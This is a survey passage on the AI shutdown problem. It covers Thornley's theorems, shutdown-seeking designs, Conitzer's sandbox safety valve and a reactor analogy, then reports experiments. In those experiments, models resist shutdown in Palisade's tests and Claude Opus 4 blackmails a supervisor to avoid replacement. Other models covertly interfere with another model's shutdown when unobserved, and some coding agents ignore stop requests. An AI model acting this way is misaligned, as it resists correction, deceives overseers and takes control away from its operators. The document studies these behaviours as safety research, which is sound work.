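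The problem disappears if the values of the two actions add up, because one agent's action then makes no difference to the other's choice. It also disappears if the manager never makes mistakes. The authors report the same failure with many other ways of combining values, including maximums and weighted sums, so it does not seem limited to this example. Their agents choose at the same moment and cannot communicate, whereas real agents might be able to agree to wait. Even so, a developer who has tested one agent's deference cannot assume that a group will defer, much as an engineer cannot multiply the failure rates of safeguards that affect each other.

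### Thornley's theorems

The off-switch game describes one kind of agent, but the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked what would follow for any agent whose preferences meet a few general conditions. He wanted agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

His first theorem covers cases where tampering with the button costs nothing and changes only the chance that it is pressed. The agent's preferences must be transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and must not depend on which other options are available. The agent must think at least one step ahead and prefer a higher chance of an outcome it likes better. It must be indifferent to shifts in probability between outcomes it considers equally good, and must not care about tampering for its own sake. Any agent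 that meets these conditions will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed.

An agent with no preference about the button would escape this result, but Thornley's second theorem suggests that such agents are rare. It again assumes transitivity and preferences that don't depend on the other options. It also assumes completeness, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or considers them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Each short run can then be exactly as good as at most one long run, so the agent is neutral about at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one. In the other 30 or more, it cares whether the run is short or long, and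 therefore whether somebody presses the button.

The third theorem covers cases where the agent must give something up to tamper with the button. It keeps the conditions of the second and also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed. If such an agent is at all patient, it will sometimes accept a worse result now to control the button later. Suppose the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. Thornley shows that it would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101 tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

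Thornley thinks training agents to dislike tampering can be only part of the answer. An agent punished for blocking the shutdown button might learn not to block it but still mislead the person who presses it, build a decoy or copy itself elsewhere. Its dislike of tampering might also be strong enough to restrain it in training but too weak when it could gain much more by tampering.

### Preferences with gaps

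Thornley proposes dropping completeness, the requirement that an agent either prefer one of any two options or value them equally. Someone may be unable to rank a career in medicine against one in music, and a slightly higher salary for the doctor may not settle the choice. If the person valued the two careers equally, any raise would settle it. Thornley calls this lack of ranking a preferential gap. He wants agents to have such gaps between all runs of different lengths, while still preferring better results among runs of the same length. Such an agent would have no reason to give anything up for a longer run, whatever it could achieve with the extra time.

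Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tried to train this behaviour in 2026. Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that their agents moved around a small grid collecting coins, and could change the length of the game by pressing a button. Training rewarded the agents for varying the length at random and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. They came close to the best possible score on both measures.

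Thorstad objects that this makes agents much less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game leaves time to collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a perfectly neutral one does so half the time, even if the extra moves would bring in a thousand coins. But much of this loss is deliberate, since an agent that always takes the thousand coins will work to stay on. The more serious worry is about ordinary upkeep, because people will not want a delivery robot that leaves recharging its battery to chance.

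*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's idea with the off-switch game. Non-Archimedean utilities are scores in which one consideration can outweigh any amount of another, so no amount of finished work could make up for evading a shutdown. Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further in *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) and suggest giving an AI the goal of being shut down.

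### Do trained models fit the theory?

Thorstad also doubts that the theorems have much bearing on the most dangerous case, in which an AI is about to cause a catastrophe and people ask it to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it for anything. A request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that gives some weight to what people want may then prefer to stop.

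This reply requires the agent to care about people to some degree, which is part of what is in dispute, but it does not require perfect alignment. Thorstad's dog often disobeys him, yet he is confident that it won't eat him. Both sides can accept the theorems and still disagree about how much concern for people ordinary training produces.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) suggest that a trained system might resist shutdown in unfamiliar situations. They assume that a system is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. For every set that favours shutdown in a new situation, others fit equally well but favour some state in which the system keeps running. If there are many such states, a system that gives enough weight to future rewards will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because trained models apply what they have learned to new cases.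 For example, a model that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake. He is probably right about the assumption, but the habits a model applies to new cases may also be unhelpful. A model rewarded for finishing tasks despite obstacles could learn to treat shutdown as an obstacle too.

A more basic doubt is whether language models pursue goals in the way the theory assumes. They first learn to predict text, and later training rewards particular kinds of answers. The result may be a collection of habits that depend heavily on the prompt, with no lasting goal that a shutdown would frustrate. A model might then accept shutdown in one conversation and resist it in another, and the theorems would predict neither. Thornley replies that his conditions describe competent agents. Companies are trying to build agents that plan ahead and pursue goals consistently,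 and the more they succeed, the better the theory will fit. Experiments are needed to show how well it fits today's models, and in some tests models have avoided a shutdown.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of safeguard to rely on. Soares and colleagues wanted a system to have no reason to resist shutdown. They thought it unwise to rely on restraints instead, because a smarter-than-human system might get around restraints that looked solid. *The Law of Stop* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same difficulties. It argues that if nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent, regulators should require limits on what the agent can do and outside controls that work without its cooperation. Reactor designers use both approaches, with a core that loses reactivity as it heats up and separate rods to shut it down. In an AI system, though, the two would not be independent, because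 an agent that had acquired a reason to resist would also have a reason to look for a way around the outside controls.

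## 2016–2026: designs for an AI fuse

If an AI system may work against its own off switch, a designer can surround the system with several different safeguards or try to make it trip the fuse itself. *Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) takes the first approach, modeled on a nuclear plant.

| Level of defence | In a nuclear plant | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A core that limits its own power | Goals and a structure that limit how far the AI can improve itself |
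| Automatic stop | Emergency rods triggered by neutron detectors | A circuit breaker triggered by the first signs of disobedience |
| Isolation | The containment building | A sandbox with little or no internet access |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to find and stop an AI that has escaped |

The second level is meant to catch a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that has been cooperating starts working against its owners. Turchin compares this turn to a sudden rise in neutrons. He argues that an AI can't hide its plan before it has decided to hide it, so the decision might be briefly readable. But that moment could be as short as a millisecond, and most neural networks do not reason in a form people can easily read.

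If each of the four levels fails 1 time in 10, and the failures are independent, all four fail 0.1⁴ of the time, or 1 in 10,000. The 1 in 10 is only an example, but elsewhere Turchin gives isolation perhaps a 10% chance of stopping a hostile AI. Four levels that weak would all fail 66% of the time (0.9⁴). With 30 such measures the figure falls to about 4%, but only if all 30 are independent.

Turchin recognises that multiplying the levels' failure rates may be wrong here, because a capable enough AI could defeat or bypass every level. If 1 AI in 100 could do that, the overall failure rate would be about 1 in 100, however well the levels worked against the other 99. A nuclear plant's levels are not fully independent either: at Fukushima, the loss of cooling damaged the containment. The outermost level is probably weaker for AI than for reactors, because fallout thins with distance and decays,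 while an escaped AI could gather resources and become harder to stop.

He also suggests using the most powerful systems as rarely as possible. If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 90% after 1,000 uses but only about 1 in 22,000 after 100,000. Rare use might suit a system that people consult on a few major scientific problems, but not a commercial product.

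Turchin concludes that his system might contain an AI of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence, meaning one far more capable than people. The system's main use would be to keep a human-level AI from becoming a superintelligence. He thinks there may be a safe operating level, like the steady power of a reactor, and guesses that it is around the ability of ten people working together.

### Making shutdown the goal

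A tripwire is a monitor that stops an AI when it does something forbidden. Its designers have to know what to look for, and a capable AI may avoid triggering it. An AI whose goal was to be shut down would have no reason to avoid the tripwire.

This idea has a precursor in theoretical work on reinforcement learning. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied an idealised agent that maximises its total reward and knows how its surroundings work. They defined death as the point after which the agent neither observes nor acts, and proved that the agent treats death like receiving zero reward for ever. It avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks death if they are always negative.

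Suppose the agent expects 0.6 points in each of ten steps. Staying on is worth 6 and dying is worth 0. If its designers subtract 1 point from every reward, staying on is worth −4, so the agent does better by dying. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does, but here dying is still worth 0. No computer could run this idealised agent, and Martin and colleagues caution that real agents may behave differently.

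In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson suggest making an agent whose goal is to be shut down useful by putting an obstacle between it and its off button. The button might be in a safe that the agent could open only with skilled hacking. An agent without that skill would work for the developers in return for their opening the safe. If it learned to hack, it would use the skill to switch itself off.

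They also argue that shutdown is an unusually safe goal for an AI to pursue single-mindedly. An AI told to make at least 1,000 paperclips may keep making more because it can never be certain that it has succeeded, whereas an AI that has shut down does nothing further.

### Conitzer's safety valve

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) turns the idea into a design with two nested sandboxes. The AI works in the inner one and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages. A simple, fast off button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one. The designers make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can get out of it. They explain the setup to the AI and give it the primary goal of shutting down quickly, with as little effect on the world as possible.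 If it can't, its goal is to help the people it is talking to.

For example, if the designers worry that the AI could gain unrestricted access to the internet, they could set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking. These would be easier than manipulating a real person, and solving them would open the inner sandbox. A weaker AI can't reach the web page or solve the puzzles, so it keeps working.

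The abilities that make the AI dangerous therefore also provide the means of stopping it, much as heat expanded the core of EBR-II and lowered its reactivity. But unlike thermal expansion, which is a physical property of the metal, Conitzer's valve works only if training has given the AI the intended goal.

That goal is also hard to define. An AI whose only goal is to be off might blow up the world to make sure it stays off, or first launch other AIs to check that it does. If its goal is to press the button, it might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then keep pressing. Conitzer suggests combining the two, so that the goal is to shut down by pressing the button. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) raises a further difficulty. An agent that learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake may stay on to keep taking them.

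An AI that wants to be off may also provoke people into switching it off, as Soares and colleagues had warned. Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers could use a slow shutdown, which first cuts the AI's computing power until it can't do much. Misbehaving would then be a worse way to get shut down than doing the work. They also see an advantage in this kind of failure, because the designers can switch off the AI and try again with a better arrangement. This reply is fair if the AI is producing disturbing pictures to annoy its users, but much weaker if the AI has found that only serious harm gets people's attention.

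Under Thornley's definition of the shutdown problem, an AI must not bring about its own shutdown. Thorstad drops this condition because he doesn't assume it would be bad for an AI to encourage its own shutdown when it is about to cause a catastrophe.

Training could also give the AI a habit that conflicts with the valve. If a company has trained its models to complete every task, Conitzer's AI might delay shutting down until it had finished the secondary task as well as possible, perhaps by making large changes in the world.

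Conitzer also worries that people may come to depend on an AI that stays inside the inner sandbox for years and then finds the way out. Going back to an older model might not help, because whatever let the AI escape, such as a newly published discovery, could help the older model escape too. He therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

### The assumptions behind the valve

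Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers who used the valve would never create a dangerous AI. It depends on four assumptions:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- Developers test an AI between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That AI presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

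He offers these mainly to show how much has to go right. The first requires designers to think of every dangerous ability in advance. The second fails if ability jumps so far between one model and the next that the first AI able to leave the inner sandbox can also leave the outer one.

The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. A reactor can usually restart after a trip, once the disturbance has passed. An AI that can leave the inner sandbox will do so every time someone turns it on, so its owner must either give up the system or strengthen the sandbox. Strengthening it may be reasonable if the ability proves harmless. But a company under pressure could keep strengthening the sandbox after each shutdown, until the AI was dangerous and still could not reach the button. This would be a bypass like those at nuclear and chemical plants, though the company could describe each step as an improvement.

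Selection poses a related problem. An AI that shuts itself down is of no further use, while a version whose training failed to instil the shutdown goal keeps working. Users and companies would tend to keep the faulty version, perhaps unknowingly.

Developers could test the valve by opening the inner sandbox and checking that the AI presses the button. Like the weekly rod test at a CANDU plant, this would check only part of the mechanism. It would show what today's AI does when developers open the sandbox, but not what a more capable AI would do after escaping on its own.

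### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Conitzer sees the valve as a supplement to other safety techniques. How much safety it adds depends on whether it fails in the same circumstances as the others. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine this question for seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as people intend.

They consider seven conditions that could defeat a technique:

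- It costs so much, in money or performance, that developers won't use it.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be well behaved.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

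| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 of 7 |
| AI feedback | Another model does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
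| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal patterns for concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | People divide hard tasks among weaker AIs and use the results to train a stronger one | 2 |

The three techniques at the top of the table are the easiest to adopt, but they share nearly all their weaknesses because they rely on similar training processes. Debate and representation engineering overlap only on the last condition, so combining them looks promising, although Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable model trained with debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses but would probably reduce performance a lot.

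These are Dung and Mai's judgements rather than measurements, and they call their analysis exploratory. Their discussion of iterated amplification lists deception and collusion as weaknesses, but their summary table does not. Two techniques can share a weakness without always failing together. But the last condition threatens every technique except Scientist AI, which is a good reason not to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

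The same condition threatens Conitzer's valve. Training that doesn't reliably instil good behaviour may not reliably instil a wish to shut down either, so the valve could fail in just the cases where the AI's other goals had gone wrong. A sandbox is more diverse in the engineering sense, since its walls don't depend on what the AI learned. But a sudden jump in ability could defeat both the sandbox and the valve.

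### How far the reactor comparison holds

The first difference between reactors and AI systems is how well people understand them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction in 2008. He has also argued that AI developers understand their systems less well than the engineers at Chernobyl understood theirs. Soviet engineers had equations for the chain reaction and knew what kept it under control, but they were wrong about how their reactor behaved in one unusual state, and that was enough to destroy it. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating whether a model will accept shutdown in an untested situation.

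This is a strong argument against claiming reactor-like reliability for an AI fuse, but a weaker one against building a fuse, because engineers often improve safeguards by studying failures. However, the engineers at Chalk River could tolerate dozens of rod failures because most did little harm, and the same may not be true of failures with a very capable AI.

A fuse also needs something to measure. Reactors can shut down automatically based on the neutron level. AI companies use capability thresholds, such as a model being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic's thresholds at 25% for how well they were quantified. Only the threshold for speeding up AI research had a fairly precise figure, and Anthropic did not explain how it would measure this.

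Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also relies on tests of dangerous capabilities to show when a model is approaching a threshold. It notes that these tests work only if the testers bring out what the model can do. If they don't, or if the model holds back, the result looks normal, like the output of a sensor stuck at a safe reading.

Reactors also have a fairly clear safe state, in which the chain reaction has stopped and something is carrying away the decay heat. For AI, *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) suggests defining a safe state as one in which the system has shut down without creating any "remote subagents", meaning other programs that keep acting for it elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that these may be hard to measure in practice. An AI that has stopped may also have left work half-finished,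 such as the moving cranes in Soares and colleagues' example. Like decay heat, these effects continue after a successful shutdown, but nobody has a formula for their size or duration.

A more fundamental difference is that a reactor does not plan. Its core behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and it does not search for weaknesses in its control rods. An AI that recognises a test might behave well until it is released. Goldstein and Robinson concede that shutdown-seeking does little to solve this problem, since an AI with another goal could pretend to seek shutdown.

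Finally, unlike a reactor, an AI system can run in many places at once. A CANDU reactor will shut down even if its two most effective rods stay up, but one surviving copy of a dangerous AI may be enough to cause harm or make more copies. Regulators accept a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for a CANDU shutdown system. If a stop command failed at that rate on each of 1,000 running copies, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

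Switching off an AI is fairly simple if it runs only in known data centres, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). To keep it there, Turchin suggests making the program too large to send over an ordinary internet connection, or running it on a one-of-a-kind supercomputer, though he notes that an AI might compress itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how widely AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. Another is how to keep a misaligned AI from using the switch to stop other AI systems, possibly including those people were using to defend themselves.

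These differences don't justify relying on a single safeguard. Dung and Mai argue that no known technique is reliable enough alone for a catastrophic risk, so using several is better even if their failures partly overlap. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For example, if ordinary training starts to produce models that resist shutdown, companies could switch to Thornley's agents with preferential gaps. AI developers therefore have good reason to use diverse layers, as reactor designers do, but they can't assume the same failure rates, which come from thousands of tests on equipment that does not change its behaviour to pass them.

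### Safeguards that postpone failure

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that some safeguards may do more harm than good even if they work for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, 4 feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls, so it would be kinder not to give it to her.

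Their argument about AI has the same structure. A serious failure will happen at some point, a more powerful AI will do more damage when it fails, and safeguards postpone the failure until the AI is more powerful. If all three claims are true, people should expect safeguards to make the eventual failure worse. For illustration, if the potential damage doubled every year, a safeguard that delayed the first failure by three years would make it eight times as bad.

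Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, because every safeguard depends on people and equipment that sometimes fail, and because preventing all harm takes far more precision than causing some. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and by then a short lapse could be disastrous.

Another reply is to limit the damage, as a net would for a falling climber. They accept that this can help in particular cases, and that handles fixed to the rock might both prevent falls and soften them, but they expect such measures to run into the same human and technical limits. They also consider the reply that people will learn from the first failure, and answer that their argument then applies again to the next climb.

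The argument depends largely on the assumption that failure is certain. In the example above, a safeguard that cut the chance of ever having a failure from 100% to 10% would be worth having even if the failure were eight times as bad, since the expected damage would fall by a fifth. But a small yearly risk adds up to near certainty if companies go on building more powerful systems indefinitely, so it matters a great deal whether they ever stop. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI Safety*, one commenter objected that the paper overlooked pausing development, which many people worried about AI consider the main safety measure. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, later examined four ways humanity might survive, two of which involve AI reaching a plateau.

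A fuse could help AI developers to stop or tempt them to build more powerful AI. Conitzer's valve is supposed to trip while an AI is still fairly weak, which warns its developers before anyone gets hurt. The argument about postponed failure no longer applies if they stop, but it still does if they strengthen the inner sandbox and continue. Turchin expects some of this behaviour, because owners who trust an elaborate set of safeguards may run more dangerous experiments. He also worries that careful developers who isolate their AI will fall behind less careful ones.

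Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether their argument applies to nuclear safety. The history of reactors supports the idea that an early, limited accident can be useful if people act on it. The Canadians did so after NRX, but the Soviet authorities largely failed to after Leningrad 1.

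## 2025–2026: tests of whether AI models accept shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began testing whether language models would let themselves be switched off. A model worked through a list of simple maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it received a warning that its next request would shut down the computer it was running on. Palisade counted a run as shutdown resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and carried on.

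In the first tests, OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, while Anthropic's Claude 4 models never did. Thorstad gives results from a larger version with 13 models. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs without an instruction to accept shutdown. Adding that instruction to the user's message cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted in most runs. The table combines Thorstad's figures for Grok 4 with two from News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies*.

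| Instruction about shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| Accept it (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Accept it even if this interrupts the task | 67% |
| Give it priority over every other instruction | 2% |
| Accept it (in the system prompt) | 97% |

Models resisted shutdown more often when the request was moved to the system prompt, and Palisade did not know why. A system prompt contains a developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Companies generally train models to give these instructions priority, so the move should have made resistance rarer.

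### Confusion, persistence or self-preservation

The models were told to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing, so they may have been unsure which instruction mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests this explanation on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| Version | Runs in which Gemini accepted shutdown at once |
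|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to accept it | 84% |
| Clear statement that shutdown has priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The DeepMind team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except immediate acceptance as a failure, even if the model only looked around first or tried to hand in its answers early. The 7% therefore does not mean that Gemini blocked the other 93% of shutdowns. The clearer instructions also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped replying, apparently taking this to be the right way to accept a shutdown. With the same wording, o3 and o4-mini did not resist in 500 runs.

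A one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated part of both experiments with o4-mini. With Palisade's instruction in the system prompt, the model resisted shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. With so few runs, the plausible range is 8% to 22%, which slightly overlaps Palisade's 21% to 26%. With DeepMind's wording, o4-mini did not resist in any of another 100 runs.

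These results are good evidence that unclear instructions caused most of the resistance in this test, but weaker evidence that clear instructions make shutdown reliable. Even 1,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 330, a bound three times the limit for a CANDU shutdown system. That figure applies only to one task and one wording. DeepMind found that Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's own, although both told the model to put shutdown first.

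Training may explain why confused models so often chose the maths, since developers reward reasoning models for solving problems with checkable answers. One reader of Palisade's first results rewrote the instructions as a scoring rule that gave the model points for allowing the shutdown. Resistance then fell to zero in 100 runs for both o3 and o4-mini. The reader had refined the wording partly by testing it on o4-mini, so that model's result is weaker evidence.

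The evidence for self-preservation is weaker. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again after the shutdown, all the models it tested resisted more often. But a similar warning from DeepMind made no difference once the instructions were clear. In that test, clear instructions were enough to override any tendency the models may have to preserve themselves.

A commenter on DeepMind's report objected that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is following the reasoning Omohundro described in 2008, even if an explicit instruction currently outweighs it. One of the investigators replied that a model that was only trying to finish its current task could produce these results, so they are not evidence of a general tendency to stay on. Both points seem right. In practice, developers can use instructions to resolve only the conflicts that someone has foreseen.

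Thorstad adds that the maths task involved no significant harm, so it is weak evidence of whether a model would stop when asked during a catastrophe. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task, and notes that most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a safety document released with the model in 2025, described a test in which Claude worked for a fictional company. Claude could read emails revealing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5pm. According to News Ghana, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in about 84% of runs. Anthropic then ran similar simulations with 16 models from several companies. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes used blackmail when it was necessary to pursue their goals.

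The wording of the prompt mattered greatly here too. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that such behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Without that language, the risk fell almost to zero. The researchers also said that businesses almost never write such prompts.

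### Models that protect other models

Later in March 2026, computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz published a study of a different situation, in which a model's work would lead to another model's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports results for eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The tested model had to assess the other model's work or manage its files at a fictional company. It also received information on how its past interactions with the other model had gone. Nobody asked it to protect the other model, and the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

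All eight models protected the other model in some runs. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown in 99.7% of runs when the two models had worked together well. Interference was less common after a bad relationship but still occurred. Some models followed their instructions when they expected people to be watching and interfered otherwise. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal is much less dangerous than covert interference because the operator knows about it and can carry out the shutdown some other way.

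The presence of another model also made some models more likely to resist their own shutdown, raising the rate from 1% to 31% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar effect in a controlled comparison of four models. Mentioning another model raised self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. At least one of the four models complied fully.

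Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley and Santa Cruz study, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models behaved this way. The models may have been playing a role, imitating stories in their training data, applying an overly broad idea of harm from their safety training, or acting on a real motive to preserve other models. Song argued that companies need to monitor models closely whatever the cause. Knowing the cause would still help developers prevent the behavior, because they could correct an overly broad idea of harm by changing the safety training.

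These findings are a problem for companies that use one AI model to supervise another, because a supervisor that protects the model it is watching is not an independent safeguard.

In September 2026 Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*, which tested 17 models. According to Financial Express, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the runs with several agents, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Interference was more common when the shutdown was harder to reverse and when more agents were present. Forbidding interference reduced it but did not eliminate it.

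The researchers gave the agents no work to finish and told them only to explore their surroundings, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). This setup rules out the conflict between task and shutdown that explained most of Palisade's results, but it may also have made the shutdown the most noticeable thing around. The agents almost stopped interfering when they had an unrelated task. They also interfered considerably less when shutdowns were presented as routine or when the other agent was a stranger.

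The 38.3% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to agents doing ordinary work. It is more relevant to an AI system that manages other systems, because interference rose again when the agents' own task triggered the shutdown. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Stuttgarter Forscher Thilo Hagendorff entdeckt* (2026) describes the agents' language as emotional, with talk of murder. Such language is common in the human writing that models learn from, so it is weak evidence about what caused the behaviour.

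### Stop requests during ordinary coding work

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of coding work rather than inventing scenarios. They used 50 tasks or sessions each from two standard coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from a set of real developers' conversations with AI. They inserted six different requests, such as a plain order to stop or a notice that the task was cancelled, at ten points in each recording. Across seven models, this gave 63,000 tests. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its authorised operator.

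The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developers' conversations. The researchers also ran a smaller set of benchmark tests without signatures. In another 32 runs per model, they hid a fake stop request in data that the model read during its task. The right response was to ignore it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature available | Failed to stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
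|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When shutdown requests were unsigned, the models faced much the same trade-off as a reactor's trip logic. Gemini rarely missed a real request but usually obeyed a fake one, the equivalent of a spurious trip. Qwen ignored every fake request and almost half of the real ones. Some apparent shutdown resistance may therefore be sensible caution about who is giving the order.

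In the developers' conversations, 61% of failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. The most common reason models gave there was that the task came first. In a benchmark test, Kimi was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and was ordered to stop. It wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But in 18.5% of the failures that models explained in the conversations, the model agreed to stop and then chose the response for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

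Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never failed in the developers' conversations, with 3,000 tests each. If those tests were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that each model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests, which would meet the CANDU limit. However, the tests reused the same 50 sessions and six messages, so they provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent tests would. The models' failure rates also vary with conditions, as the Chernobyl rods' did. Fable 5's failure rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23% without the signature check.

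Biyani and colleagues measured whether a model would agree to stop, not whether it could prevent a shutdown. If a model doesn't cooperate, an operator can still end the program from outside. But in 77% of the failures in runs without signatures, the model carried on without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for open refusals would have missed most of them.

### What contrived tests can show

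A contrived test can show that a model is capable of a behaviour and which changes make it more or less common, but not how often it will occur in ordinary use, because researchers choose the situation, often to make resistance likely. Comparisons between conditions are usually more informative than individual rates. For example, the rise from 1% to 31% when Gemini 3 Pro had information about another model is harder to dismiss than either figure alone.

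*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model decides whether a better-performing system should replace an older one. The model decides once in the role of the older system and again in the role of the replacement. The performance figures are the same both times, so a change of answer must come from the role. The model also answers as a neutral judge, which helps to distinguish bias from the difficulty of the decision itself.

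A model may also recognise that it is in a test. It might then behave better than usual, or treat the shutdown as a puzzle and behave worse. Google DeepMind found signs of the second effect. When Gemini was instructed in advance to accept the shutdown, 89% of its failures included written reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. Anthropic saw the opposite pattern in its simulated companies, where models misbehaved more when they treated the situation as real in their reasoning. Researchers therefore cannot correct for test recognition by assuming that real behaviour is always worse or always better.

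Outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise Biyani and colleagues' tests as tests when they came from real developers' conversations instead of benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it does not prove that the tested models mistook the tests for real work.

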